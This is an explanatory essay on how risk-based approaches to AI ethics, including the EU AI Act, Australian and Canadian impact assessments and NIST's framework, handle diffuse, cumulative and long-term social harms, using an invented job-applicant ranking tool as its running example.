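# Risk-based approaches to AI ethics and their ability to capture diffuse and long-term social harms

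## What risk means and what kinds of harm are at issue

A risk-based approach to AI ethics means judging an artificial intelligence (AI) system by how likely it is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. Companies use these judgements to decide whether a product is ready for sale, public agencies to decide whether to buy it, and legislators to decide how strictly to regulate it. The European Union's AI Act, the most extensive law on AI, sorts systems by risk. In a *risk assessment*, someone lists the harms a system could cause, estimates the probability and severity of each, and decides what to do about them. An *impact assessment* is a documented study of how a system may affect people, rights or society, usually completed before anyone uses it.

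The method is older than AI and comes from several fields. Ideas about risk developed alongside insurance, as the legal scholar Kaminski recounts in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, and they still focus on populations rather than individuals. Much of the vocabulary comes from safety engineers, who needed to know which part of a machine could injure somebody, how often and how badly. US health and environmental regulators introduced numerical estimates of risk. In 1958 Congress barred any food additive that research suggested might cause cancer, in a provision known as the Delaney Clause, but between the 1960s and the 1980s federal agencies moved towards calculating the size of a risk and weighing it against the cost of reducing it. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required a public study of environmental effects before a project starts, which several writers have since taken as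 a model for AI. Companies developed enterprise risk management, a continuing internal process for finding and lowering risks, partly to avoid lawsuits and fines.

Much of this work concerned events, such as a machine crushing a hand or a reactor leaking. Cancer was always an awkward case, because years pass between exposure and tumour and nobody can say for certain which exposure caused it. AI systems cause events too, but some of the worries about them concern social changes that have no date and no single victim, such as a job market that slowly closes to one sort of applicant. Can a method built for identifiable events also capture such changes?

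### A tool that ranks job applicants

In an invented example, a company sells software that scores job applications and ranks the applicants. Several hundred employers buy it, and their recruiters seldom reach the bottom of the list. Under the AI Act, the company is the *provider*, the organisation that develops a system or puts it on the market, and each employer is a *deployer*, an organisation that uses one. The company trained its scoring model on past hiring decisions, and the model gives somewhat lower scores to people with a gap in their work history. Many of those people stopped work to raise children or care for a relative, and many are women.

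The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), which covers AI in federal departments, lists recruitment first among the areas where officials should take particular care.

### From hazard to residual risk

A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. In the example, the hazard is the lower score the model gives for a career gap. The lower score is a hazard even if no one ever loses a job because of it.

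Definitions of *harm* vary. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), an international guide for people who write product standards, limits harm to injury or damage to health, property or the environment. An applicant whom the software wrongly puts at the bottom of a list has usually suffered none of these. OPSS, the British product safety office, uses a wider definition that includes mental, social and economic effects. In *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), harm can also fall on groups, society and the planet. The legal scholar Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in defining harm as a wrongful setback to an interest, which includes the breach of a right even if nobody is physically hurt. Similarly, harm here means a setback to an interest that ought to be protected, whether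 the interest belongs to a person, a group or a society, so the setback of losing to a better candidate does not count.

The AI Act and the ISO/IEC guide define *risk* in almost the same words, as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The guide breaks probability down into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of an event that can cause harm, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the damage. For the ranking tool, these would be how many people with career gaps apply, how often their scores drop far enough to matter, and whether a recruiter is likely to notice. Severity depends on how bad the harm is and, among other things, whether the person can recover from it, so missing one interview is less severe than losing access to a profession.

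Risk also differs from harm in that it concerns what may happen, whereas courts normally treat harm as something that has already happened. Kaminski adds that the word "risk" suggests choice, since people avoid dangers but take risks for some benefit. Calling a possible harm a risk already implies weighing it against a benefit.

Most systems could cause more than one harm. *Expected harm* adds them up, weighting the severity of each by its probability. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, call the same quantity expected risk and write it as

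Expected harm = Σ P(E) × s(E)

where E stands for each possible harmful event, P(E) for its probability and s(E) for its severity. Suppose that in a year's use at one employer there is a 10 per cent chance that the tool keeps carers off the shortlists, with a severity of 30 on some agreed scale, and a 50 per cent chance that it misreads a few applications in unusual file formats, with a severity of 2. Expected harm is then 0.1 × 30 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, and the less likely harm accounts for three quarters of it.

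*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after safeguards. It is almost never zero, so ISO/IEC advise writers of standards to avoid the word "safe" where possible and to prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet". They define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, which means that something safe can still carry tolerable risk.

### The steps of an assessment

An assessor first establishes the system's scope, including what it is for, who will use it and whom it will affect. The people affected are often not the users. Employers use the ranking tool, for example, but applicants do not, and NIST warns that an AI system can harm people who never use it. ISO/IEC would also include in the scope any misuse that a supplier can readily predict, such as a busy recruiter treating the score as the decision. Under the Australian guidance, officials describe the problem they want to solve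 without mentioning AI, then consider solutions that don't use it.

The assessor then lists possible harms, estimates the probability and severity of each, and compares the result with a threshold, the level of risk that the organisation is prepared to tolerate. This threshold is not calculated. ISO/IEC base it on "the current values of society", and NIST leaves it to organisations, within applicable laws and norms.

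If a risk exceeds the threshold, somebody has to reduce it. ISO/IEC rank changing the design first, adding guards second and informing the user third, on the grounds that experience shows guards fail and people ignore instructions. The company could retrain its model so that career gaps no longer lower the score. Failing that, an employer could have a recruiter read a sample of the low-ranked applications. A paragraph in the manual would be the weakest remedy. The assessor then estimates the risk again and repeats the cycle until the remaining risk is tolerable. Monitoring continues while the system is in use, with a new assessment after any material change, such as when an employer who bought the tool to sort applications starts using it for promotions.

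### What happens to a score of six

Few organisations have the figures needed to calculate expected harm, so many use a grid with five levels of likelihood and five of severity. Suppose one buyer of the ranking tool is an Australian government department. Its assessing officer considers whether the tool will cause people with career gaps to miss out on interviews. The company found only a small effect in its own tests, so the officer rates the likelihood as "unlikely", the second level. For severity, the officer chooses "moderate", the third level, which the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence guidance table* defines for discrimination as noticeable harm to certain people or groups that calls for a targeted response. Multiplying the two levels gives a score of six out of a possible 25.

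The ratings in the grid below come from the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI*. The agency uses only words, so the numbers in brackets have been added to show the products that organisations with numerical grids would record.

| Likelihood | Insignificant (1) | Minor (2) | Moderate (3) | Major (4) | Severe (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (5) | Medium (5) | Medium (10) | High (15) | High (20) | High (25) |
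| Likely (4) | Medium (4) | Medium (8) | Medium (12) | High (16) | High (20) |
| Possible (3) | Low (3) | Medium (6) | Medium (9) | High (12) | High (15) |
| Unlikely (2) | Low (2) | Low (4) | Medium (6) | Medium (8) | High (10) |
| Rare (1) | Low (1) | Low (2) | Low (3) | Medium (4) | Medium (5) |

The officer's six is a Medium. (Words and products do not always agree: a ten is Medium for an almost certain but minor harm and High for an unlikely but severe one.)

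The officer rates eight categories of risk this way, including privacy, security and public confidence in government. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Inherent risk assessment*, the highest rating becomes the rating for the whole project, and colleagues who disagree on a rating choose the higher one. They don't add the ratings together, so eight Mediums give the same overall rating as one Medium and seven Lows. If all eight are Low, the officer can ask a superior to approve the project and close the assessment, with a plan for monitoring. According to the Digital Transformation Agency, a single Medium is enough to require a full assessment, with further work on matters such as fairness, reliability and how people can contest a decision. Departments have until 15 December 2026 to implement the requirement.

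A score of six therefore adds work but does not stop the purchase. Suppose the department has a recruiter read every application with a career gap, and the officer now judges the harm "rare". The score falls to three and the rating to Low. This is the residual risk, which the department will probably accept.

### Regulating a risk and risk-based regulation

When a law regulates a risk, that risk is the reason for the rule. In *risk-based regulation*, the size of the risk also determines how strict the rule is. Gasiola and colleagues draw this distinction and point out that a single law can do both, as the AI Act does.

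The Delaney Clause banned any food additive that research suggested might cause cancer, however small the danger. It regulated a risk but was not risk-based, because a risk-based scheme would have set different limits for different additives. Philip Hampton's influential 2005 report for the British government took the risk-based approach, urging regulators to concentrate their inspections where the risk was greatest. A rule that all hiring software must pass a discrimination test before sale would regulate a risk without being risk-based. A risk-based rule might require the test for software that ranks applicants, but only a notice to users for software that books interview rooms.

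A harm can be used to justify a law or to decide which products the law treats more strictly, and objections to one use do not necessarily apply to the other. For example, a person may think that damage to equality is an excellent reason for a law but doubt that anyone can measure it precisely enough to sort products by it.

### Kinds of harm

Harms differ in whose interests they damage. Smuha illustrates this with a biased facial recognition system. *Individual harm* falls on an identifiable person, here a person of colour who suffers discrimination because of the system. *Collective harm* is the sum of such harms across a group, whose members may be strangers to one another. *Societal harm* is harm to an interest of society at large. In this case, that is the interest in living among people who treat each other as equals, which people share even if the system never scans them.

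The hiring tool can cause all three kinds of harm. A mother returning to work suffers an individual harm when she loses an interview she should have had. The lost interviews of all the carers who apply make up a collective harm. If equal access to work weakens as a result, the loss extends to people who have no career gap and are not looking for a job, which Smuha would call a societal harm. In her view, this harm is more than the sum of the lost interviews, though that claim needs a separate argument.

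Other terms describe how a harm spreads and when it appears. A *diffuse harm* is spread across so many people that each person's share is small or hard to notice. If the tool requires every applicant to give slightly more personal information than the job calls for, hardly anyone will complain, but millions of people may each lose a little privacy over a few years. A *distributional harm* lies in how losses and gains are divided. For example, the tool may shift jobs from carers to people with unbroken careers. An assessor who looked only at totals would miss this if employers still hired as many people as before and filled every post competently.

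*Cumulative harm* builds up from many effects that are each minor. A single job rejection, for example, is a minor harm. But an applicant might apply to twenty employers, each of which invites one applicant in ten. If the recruiters judge independently, the chance of at least one invitation is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. If they all rely on the same score with the same cut-off, the applicant passes everywhere or nowhere, and the chance stays at 10 per cent. *Long-term harm* appears, or becomes irreversible, years or decades after the decision that led to it. Carers who miss junior posts today will be missing from the senior posts of 2040, and correcting the software then will not give them the years of experience they missed.

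These labels overlap, and most of them can apply to a single harm. Because the tool gives a lower score for career gaps, one mother loses an interview and carers as a group lose a great many. Those interviews go to other people, the same thing happens at each employer that uses the tool, and over time fewer of the managers who do the hiring are carers. The department's figure of six covers only the interviews that people may lose at that department. An assessor would have to follow the scores through several hundred employers and over many years to quantify the rest. Gasiola and colleagues use the probability that a résumé-scoring tool causes broader harm to society as an example of an estimate that is expensive to make, especially for small and medium-sized companies.

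## How the EU AI Act sorts AI by risk

Under the EU's AI Act, the ranking tool's purpose determines how strictly the law treats it, so nobody has to make that estimate to find out. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, adopted it in 2024, and it has applied in stages since February 2025. Article 3(2) defines risk in the familiar way, by probability and severity, but the Act sorts AI systems mostly by purpose, because legislators judged in advance which uses were dangerous.

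| Level | Examples | Main duties | Apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited (Article 5) | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work | No sale or use | February 2025; latest additions, 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk: listed uses (Annex III) | Hiring, credit scoring, marking exams | Risk management, documentation, human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk: regulated products (Annex I) | AI safety components in medical devices or lifts | Largely the same | 2 August 2028 |
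| Transparency (Article 50) | Chatbots, deepfakes | Telling people that AI is involved | 2 August 2026 |
| Everything else | Spam filters, shopping recommendations | None concerning risk | – |

### From prohibition to no duties

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview counts nine prohibited practices, among them untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet and predicting that a particular person will commit a crime. Most of these prohibitions apply however small the damage in a given case. The ban on manipulative techniques is different, since it requires actual or likely "significant harm" to a person or group. An app that nudges ten million people into spending slightly more than they meant to would probably escape it. (A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, does mention harms that accumulate over time, in connection with the exploitation of vulnerable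 people.)

An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that existing EU safety law covers and that needs an independent check before sale. It can also be high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Because Annex III covers only specific uses within these areas, most software in a school or a personnel department is not high-risk.

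The transparency duties are meant to prevent deception. Providers must let people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless it is obvious, and must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text so that machines can detect them. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. These duties can also apply to high-risk systems. They may be the only duties in the Act that matter for a companion chatbot that somebody talks to for four hours a day, apart from the prohibitions and the separate rules for the underlying general-purpose model.

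The remaining systems face no mandatory risk requirements under the Act, though data protection, consumer and discrimination law still apply. They include some of the most widely used AI, such as systems that choose the next video on a platform, order search results, suggest products or route traffic. In 2023 the Parliament voted to add the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms to the high-risk list, but the final Act left them out. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires those platforms to assess their own risks. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, cites the platforms' potential to cause "complex and large societal harms" as a reason for the Commission to supervise AI on them, but it leaves the high-risk list unchanged.

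### Can the ranking tool escape the high-risk level?

Point 4(a) of Annex III covers AI for recruiting or selecting people, including software that filters applications and evaluates candidates. One of the European Commission's *Employment* examples closely matches the ranking tool. That example is a system that compares applicants with a job description or past hiring data and produces a list such as the "top 5 candidates". It is high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because its scores are a primary input to their decision. Another example is a background checker that flags unexplained employment gaps.

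The tool's risk level under the Act doesn't depend on how many employers buy it or whether its scores turn out to be biased.

A provider can still argue that its system falls under Article 6(3), which exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to interpret the Act's four grounds for this exemption, none of which the company would meet.

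The company might first argue that ranking is a *narrow procedural task*. The draft accepts this ground for software that converts files or removes duplicates, but not for software that assigns a score or a rank. The tool also doesn't *improve the result of a completed human activity*, because recruiters see the ranking before they have judged anyone. The third ground, *detecting deviations from earlier decisions*, also requires a completed human assessment, so it would suit an audit of last year's hiring. The company's strongest argument is probably the fourth, that the ranking is only *preparatory* to a recruiter's decision. But the Commission limits preparation to tasks like indexing documents or supplying general background, and excludes systems that evaluate the particular case.

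An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, and profiling includes using personal data to predict how someone will perform at work.

The company could build a product that the Commission would exempt, such as software that organises the information in CVs so that recruiters can search it, or software that schedules interviews. Splitting the ranking tool into modules that each look exempt would not work, because the draft treats components that jointly influence a decision as one system. Software that ranks vacancies for a job-seeker and shows the result only to that person falls outside point 4(a) altogether, even if millions of job-seekers use it.

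Under the draft, a system that meets one of the four grounds counts as posing no significant risk even though "certain risks might remain", and there is no separate risk test. So neither the listing nor the exemption requires anyone to estimate the probability or severity of harm. This makes the law easier to apply and predict. But if legislators overlooked a dangerous use, evidence about a particular product cannot bring it into the high-risk level until somebody amends the list.

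Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. They must document their reasoning and enter the system in an EU database. An authority that finds a system wrongly exempted can order corrections, and there are penalties for deliberate evasion. In 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing the database entry, the EU's data protection authorities objected, and legislators kept a shorter version in which providers must still name the ground for the exemption but no longer have to summarise their reasons. Outsiders can therefore see that a company has claimed an exemption, but they have to rely on an authority to find out whether the claim is valid.

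### What Article 9 requires of the company

Once the high-risk rules apply, a provider must run a risk management system for as long as the product is in use. The steps are similar to those in the ISO/IEC guide. The company first identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when employers use the tool as intended. These include the lower score for a career gap, because freedom from discrimination is a fundamental right and most of the applicants with gaps may be women. The company then estimates and evaluates the risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter never scrolling past the first page. It also evaluates any risks it finds by monitoring the tool after sale.

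The remedies come next, in much the same order as in the guide, starting with changes to the design. The company must test the tool against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand, and consider whether it is likely to adversely affect children or other vulnerable groups. Other articles require the company to examine its training data for bias, keep technical documentation and design the tool so that a human can oversee it.

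The Act requires residual risk to be "acceptable" but sets no figure for it, so the company makes that judgement. Critics point out that the company may have no good way to calculate the probabilities and severities it uses. No outside body checks the result for hiring software before sale. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can require an outside check.

Article 9(3) limits the required risk management to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's design or development, or by supplying technical information. The penalty for career gaps clearly qualifies, since the provider can retrain its model. The text does not settle whether the provider must also address the risk that twenty employers reject the same applicant because of the same score. Each employer bought the tool separately, and a better model would still give all twenty the same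 score, so the provider could plausibly say that this is outside its control. But it could warn its customers about the problem, or vary the order of candidates with nearly equal scores, and either remedy would arguably bring the risk within Article 9.

### Which employers must assess fundamental rights

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use a high-risk system. This applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services such as education, healthcare or housing, and anyone who uses AI to score people's creditworthiness or price their life or health insurance. Systems used in critical infrastructure are exempt.

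This divides users of the ranking tool rather oddly. A town council that buys it must assess it under Article 27, but a supermarket chain that uses it to fill ten thousand jobs a year does not have to. A bank must assess its credit-scoring software but can use the ranking tool to hire staff without an Article 27 assessment. An applicant who needs a job is not obviously better placed when the employer is private, though the rule has a rationale, since people depend on public services and often cannot go elsewhere.

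The council has to describe how it will use the tool, for how long and how often, which categories of people and groups the tool is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them. It also has to explain how humans will oversee the tool and what it will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. It then notifies the market surveillance authority, the national regulator, of the results. These requirements are sensible, and having to identify affected groups gives the council a reason to consider carers as a class. But each assessment covers only one deployer's use of the tool. If thirty councils buy it, each will write its own assessment without having to consider how the others use it.

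Regulation 2026/1744 lets deployers reuse relevant parts of the impact assessments they already carry out under data protection law, and requires the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, to produce a questionnaire. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, a legal article on public-sector deployers, argues that Article 27 sets a minimum standard that national authorities can exceed. It argues that the duties on providers, by contrast, are the same across the EU and serve mainly to let products circulate freely. If that is right, a country could demand closer scrutiny from its own councils but could not add to what the company must do before selling the tool.

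### Where society appears in the text

The Act's stated aims are broader than these duties. Under Article 1, the Act aims to ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, "including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection". Recital 5 lists "societal" harm alongside physical, psychological and economic harm.

Society appears much less often in the articles that impose obligations. The exemption in Article 6(3) depends on risk to the health, safety or fundamental rights "of natural persons". Article 9 covers health, safety and fundamental rights but not democracy, and Article 27 covers people and groups. The environment appears mainly in voluntary codes of conduct and in the duty to report serious incidents, which applies after the damage has happened.

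An assessor who covers fundamental rights also covers democracy to some extent, because Article 1 treats democracy as part of those rights. The EU Charter protects free expression and the right to vote in European and local elections, and Annex III includes AI meant to influence how people vote. But in practice, an assessor who works through the Charter will look for a person whose right the system infringes. The ranking tool may breach a carer's right to equal treatment, and Article 9 deals with that well enough. The assessment form has no obvious place for the harm Smuha describes to everyone's interest in living among equals.

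Article 7 comes closest to addressing diffuse harms. It lets the Commission add uses to Annex III, based on criteria that include how widely people use a system, whether the harm could reach many people or fall disproportionately on one group, whether those affected can realistically opt out, and how easily the outcome can be reversed. These are the kinds of questions critics of risk assessment want asked. However, the criteria mention "society at large" only when they discuss benefits, so the Commission must weigh a system's benefits to society against harms that the Act describes in terms of people and groups.

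The Commission can add a new use to the list only if it falls within one of the eight existing areas and poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that of the uses already listed. Social media feeds might just about fit under democratic processes. Adding companion chatbots or supermarket pricing algorithms would probably require new legislation, however many people they affected.

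### The 2026 amendment

The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for regulated products. Shortly before the first date, legislators postponed both through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it took effect three days later. The Annex III rules, including those for hiring, now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and those for regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

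The main reason for the delay was missing standards. A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the corresponding part of the Act. This is a great help because the Act itself requires only that risk be acceptable. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still in preparation. The European Parliament and Council also blamed member states for being slow to set up their national authorities, and concluded that keeping the original date would have raised costs unjustifiably.

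The amendment made some rules stricter and loosened others. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, as well as systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. AI in machinery will come mainly under machinery law, and smaller companies get simpler paperwork. Providers and deployers of all kinds may now, under strict conditions, process sensitive data such as ethnicity or health to check for bias. This could help an employer who suspects the ranking tool is biased, but the new provision does not require the employer to check.

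In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European firms, including Airbus and ASML, had asked for a longer delay of two years, complaining that the rules were unclear and overlapping. That November, before the Commission had formally proposed the wider package of digital reforms, over a hundred civil society organisations attacked it as a rollback of people's rights. Both complaints have some merit. It is unreasonable to expect a small software company to work out standards that dozens of experts have failed to write in three years. For people applying for jobs, however, the delay could last much longer than sixteen months.

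The Act largely exempts systems already on the market. A company that sells the first copy of a system before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same model to private employers, without meeting the high-risk requirements, until it significantly changes the design. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the new date gives companies more time to use it, and the amendment confirms that one copy on the market is enough. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but there is no such deadline for systems sold to private employers. A provider with a biased tool on the market could therefore find it cheaper to leave the tool alone than to improve it.

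### South Korea and Colorado

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also identifies uses by sector. Its *high-impact* category covers AI that may significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights in fields such as energy, healthcare, hiring and lending. The law has no prohibited level. Operators of high-impact systems must manage risks, explain results and provide human oversight, but they only have to make an effort to assess the effect on basic rights beforehand. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly 20,000 US dollars, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

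Colorado's 2024 law defined harm more narrowly, as discrimination. It treated a system as high-risk if it was a substantial factor in a *consequential decision*, such as one about a job, a loan, housing or healthcare. Within that limit, it went further than Article 27 by requiring private employers, with some exceptions for small ones, to assess the impact of their hiring software every year. After industry objected to the cost, legislators voted in 2025 to postpone the law from February to June 2026. Neither the Korean categories nor the Colorado ones would cover a recommender system merely because a very large number of people use it.

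## Questionnaires, scores and management standards

Under the Australian method, an officer picks a likelihood and a severity from a grid. Canadian federal officials instead fill in a long questionnaire, and software adds up points for their answers. This questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, is compulsory for automated systems that make or support administrative decisions. The Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an administrative decision as any decision that could affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. The questionnaire's list of such decisions includes hiring.

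### How Canada adds up the answers

The May 2026 version of the tool has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. The risk points come from six areas: data (up to 55), impact (52), the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8). The Secretariat, which maintains the tool, assigns points to each question by judging its relative significance, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. The weights are therefore policy choices, and they allow the source and sensitivity of a system's data to add slightly more to the score than its impact can.

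The risk points add up to the *raw impact score*. The tool deducts 15 per cent from this score only if the safeguards receive at least 80 per cent of their maximum points, a threshold that is currently 62 points. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level.

| Level | Share of maximum score | Peer reviewers | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little to no impact | 0–25% | None | Software may decide alone | None |
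| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one | Software may decide alone | None |
| III: high | 51–75% | At least one | A human | Head of the department |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | At least two | A human | Treasury Board |

The reviewer numbers come from guidance by the Government of Canada (2025). The last two columns follow the 2024 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which makes the questionnaire compulsory. Some duties apply at every level, such as consulting lawyers, monitoring outcomes and giving people a way to challenge a decision.

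Officials complete the questionnaire when they start designing a system and again before they put it into use. They must publish the final version and review it on a schedule. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people.

### The ranking tool in a Canadian department

Suppose a Canadian department buys the ranking tool. Its officials record that a private company developed the software, that the algorithm is a trade secret, and that it relies on patterns in data. They tick "employment" as the type of decision. They also tick "partial automation", because recruiters still choose whom to interview.

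Several questions in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) could reveal the penalty for career gaps. The most direct is whether officials have checked for variables that could be proxies for protected characteristics, since a career gap is a fairly obvious proxy for sex. Others concern bias in the training data, differences in performance between groups, and the effect on people whom the system wrongly overlooks. A careful team would probably find the problem, but one that had never thought about carers could answer all of these questions without noticing it.

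Now suppose the answers add up to 90 points. That is 53 per cent of 169, so the tool is at Level III. If the department's safeguards earn 62 points, the score falls to 76.5, or 45 per cent, and the tool moves down to Level II. With 61 points for safeguards it would stay at Level III. Recruiters would then have to make the final decision, whereas Level II has no such rule. (Removing the recruiters later would change one of the answers and require a new assessment.)

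The deduction applies to the whole raw score, regardless of which safeguards earned it. Audit logs and privacy reviews can therefore offset points the department received because its software may discriminate. This is a crude way to estimate residual risk, because nobody has to show that a safeguard reduces the particular harm.

Canadian officials who do not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. If a department does not know how long a rejection affects someone's career, it can record the effect as brief. This rule matters most for long-term and diffuse harms, which departments are least likely to have studied. Australian officers, by contrast, choose the higher rating when they disagree.

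### A hiring pilot that scored 33

The Secretariat has used the questionnaire to assess software for its own hiring. Its human resources division planned a pilot in which about 350 candidates for administrative and executive posts would record spoken answers to interview questions. Software from a company called Knockri would transcribe the answers, look for descriptions of desired workplace behaviours, and calculate what percentage of those behaviours each answer described.

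The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* list the points for every answer, which add up to a raw score of 33. Sixteen of those points concern data, including four because the software connects to other IT systems and eight because an outside organisation collected the training data and the candidates' answers. Officials chose "little to no impact" in five areas (rights, equality and privacy, health, economic interests, and the environment). Each added one point, so together they added one point more than the IT connection.

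The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat set maximums of 126 points for risk and 46 for safeguards in an earlier version of the tool, apparently the one used for this score. On those figures, the pilot's 33 risk points were 26 per cent of the maximum, just inside Level II. Its safeguards earned 37 points, or 80.4 per cent, just enough for the deduction, which reduced the risk score to 28, or 22 per cent, and put the pilot in Level I.

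With one fewer point for safeguards, the pilot would have stayed in Level II and needed a peer reviewer. It earned one of its 37 safeguard points for consulting people outside the federal government. The officials had consulted academics and international organisations but did not list any candidates or trade unions. The deduction matters less when a score is not close to a boundary between levels. Another assessment published by the Government of Canada also earned 37 points for safeguards, and the deduction lowered its score from 54 to 46, which left it in Level II.

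At Level I, the department had to publish a general explanation of how the system contributes to decisions. It did not have to arrange a peer review, give candidates advance notice or train its staff.

The officials also had to justify their ratings in writing. They gave the impact on economic interests the lowest rating, little to none, because those interests depend mainly on the labour market and "the number of job openings remains static". They also assumed that many candidates already had jobs. They are right that the total number of openings doesn't change, but any distributional harm would lie in who gets the jobs.

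They also answered "No" when asked whether the system used personal information as input, although candidates would submit voice recordings. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary for Using Artificial Intelligence to Automate Candidate Evaluations* covers the same pilot and lists nine risks, including inaccurate assessments and bias linked to disability or cultural differences.

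The Level I rating had some basis for this pilot. A human adviser was to review every candidate, anyone could ask for an in-person interview instead, and the department planned to compare scores across demographic groups where it could. Human interviewers are biased too, and they would have needed more than 400 hours to see 400 people. Publication is also valuable because outsiders can read the officials' reasoning and object to it, and few private employers offer anything comparable.

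The pilot's questionnaire lacked some questions, such as one about proxies. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has since added 14 risk questions and seven on safeguards. After an earlier consultation, its *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* had listed the scoring system and the adequacy of measures for low-impact projects as matters for future reviews. The 80 per cent rule and the 15 per cent deduction are still in place.

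### Society in the Canadian questions

None of the risk questions concerns harm to society at large. In the 2025 wording, "Canadian society" appears only in a question about the positive impacts officials expect. Article 7 of the EU's AI Act has the same imbalance.

The questions on rights, equality, health and economic interests all refer to "individuals", even though the Secretariat's instructions also mention communities. Two questions deal with the environment and one with major effects on the department's staff. Officials must also say whether some groups of clients will suffer the worst effects, so the questionnaire partly covers how effects are distributed. It also covers how long they last, with answers ranging from "brief" to "perpetual".

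Harm that accumulates across organisations is harder to find, because officials record whether they bought a commercial product but not how many other organisations use it. Each department therefore assesses only its own use of the ranking tool, as councils do under Article 27 of the AI Act. The assessments are public, so the Secretariat could fix part of this quite easily by searching them for products that appear repeatedly.

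### NIST's voluntary framework

The US has no equivalent questionnaire for companies. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) is voluntary, applies to any sector and produces no score. NIST developed it over 18 months with more than 240 organisations. The framework divides risk management into four functions.

*Govern* covers the whole organisation. The ranking tool's maker would assign responsibilities, train its staff and decide how much risk to tolerate, and its executives would answer for the decisions. The other three functions apply to a particular system. To *map* the risks, the company would describe what the tool is for, where employers will use it and whom it could affect, including applicants who never see it. To *measure* them, it would choose tests, such as comparing how often people with and without career gaps are shortlisted. To *manage* them, it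 would rank the risks, decide which to reduce first and consider whether to release the product.

Under the measure function, organisations should also document the risks they cannot or will not measure. This is useful for societal harm because a company that cannot quantify weaker equality in the labour market can still record it as an unmeasured risk. A points system like Canada's tends to hide such a gap because an unknown answer receives the lowest score, which suggests low risk.

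NIST's framework divides harms into three classes: harm to people, to organisations and to ecosystems. Harm to people includes harm to individuals, to groups and to society, and the societal harms include damage to democratic participation and access to education. Harm to organisations includes financial loss and damage to reputation. Harm to ecosystems includes damage to the natural environment and to connected systems such as supply chains and global finance. NIST also recognises that risks can be long-term or systemic, and can come from interactions between AI systems. The framework therefore includes nearly every kind of harm that critics worry about, but the company using it decides which of them to examine and can stop after the ones that threaten its own business.

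In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, which may shorten the framework's list of harms. More than a year later, NIST still described the revised version as in progress. The original text remained online, and in July 2026 it still included a provision, Govern 3, that gives priority to diversity and inclusion in the workforce that manages AI risks. By the end of September, NIST had renamed its general page on AI "Super intelligence" but still listed the framework there under its old name.

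The framework is voluntary, so companies would still be free to consider all of these subjects after the deletions. However, many organisations use such documents as checklists, and a harm missing from a checklist is easier to forget. NIST is still adding to the framework. It published a supplement on generative AI in 2024 and released a plan for another on critical infrastructure in April 2026.

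### Three standards from ISO and IEC

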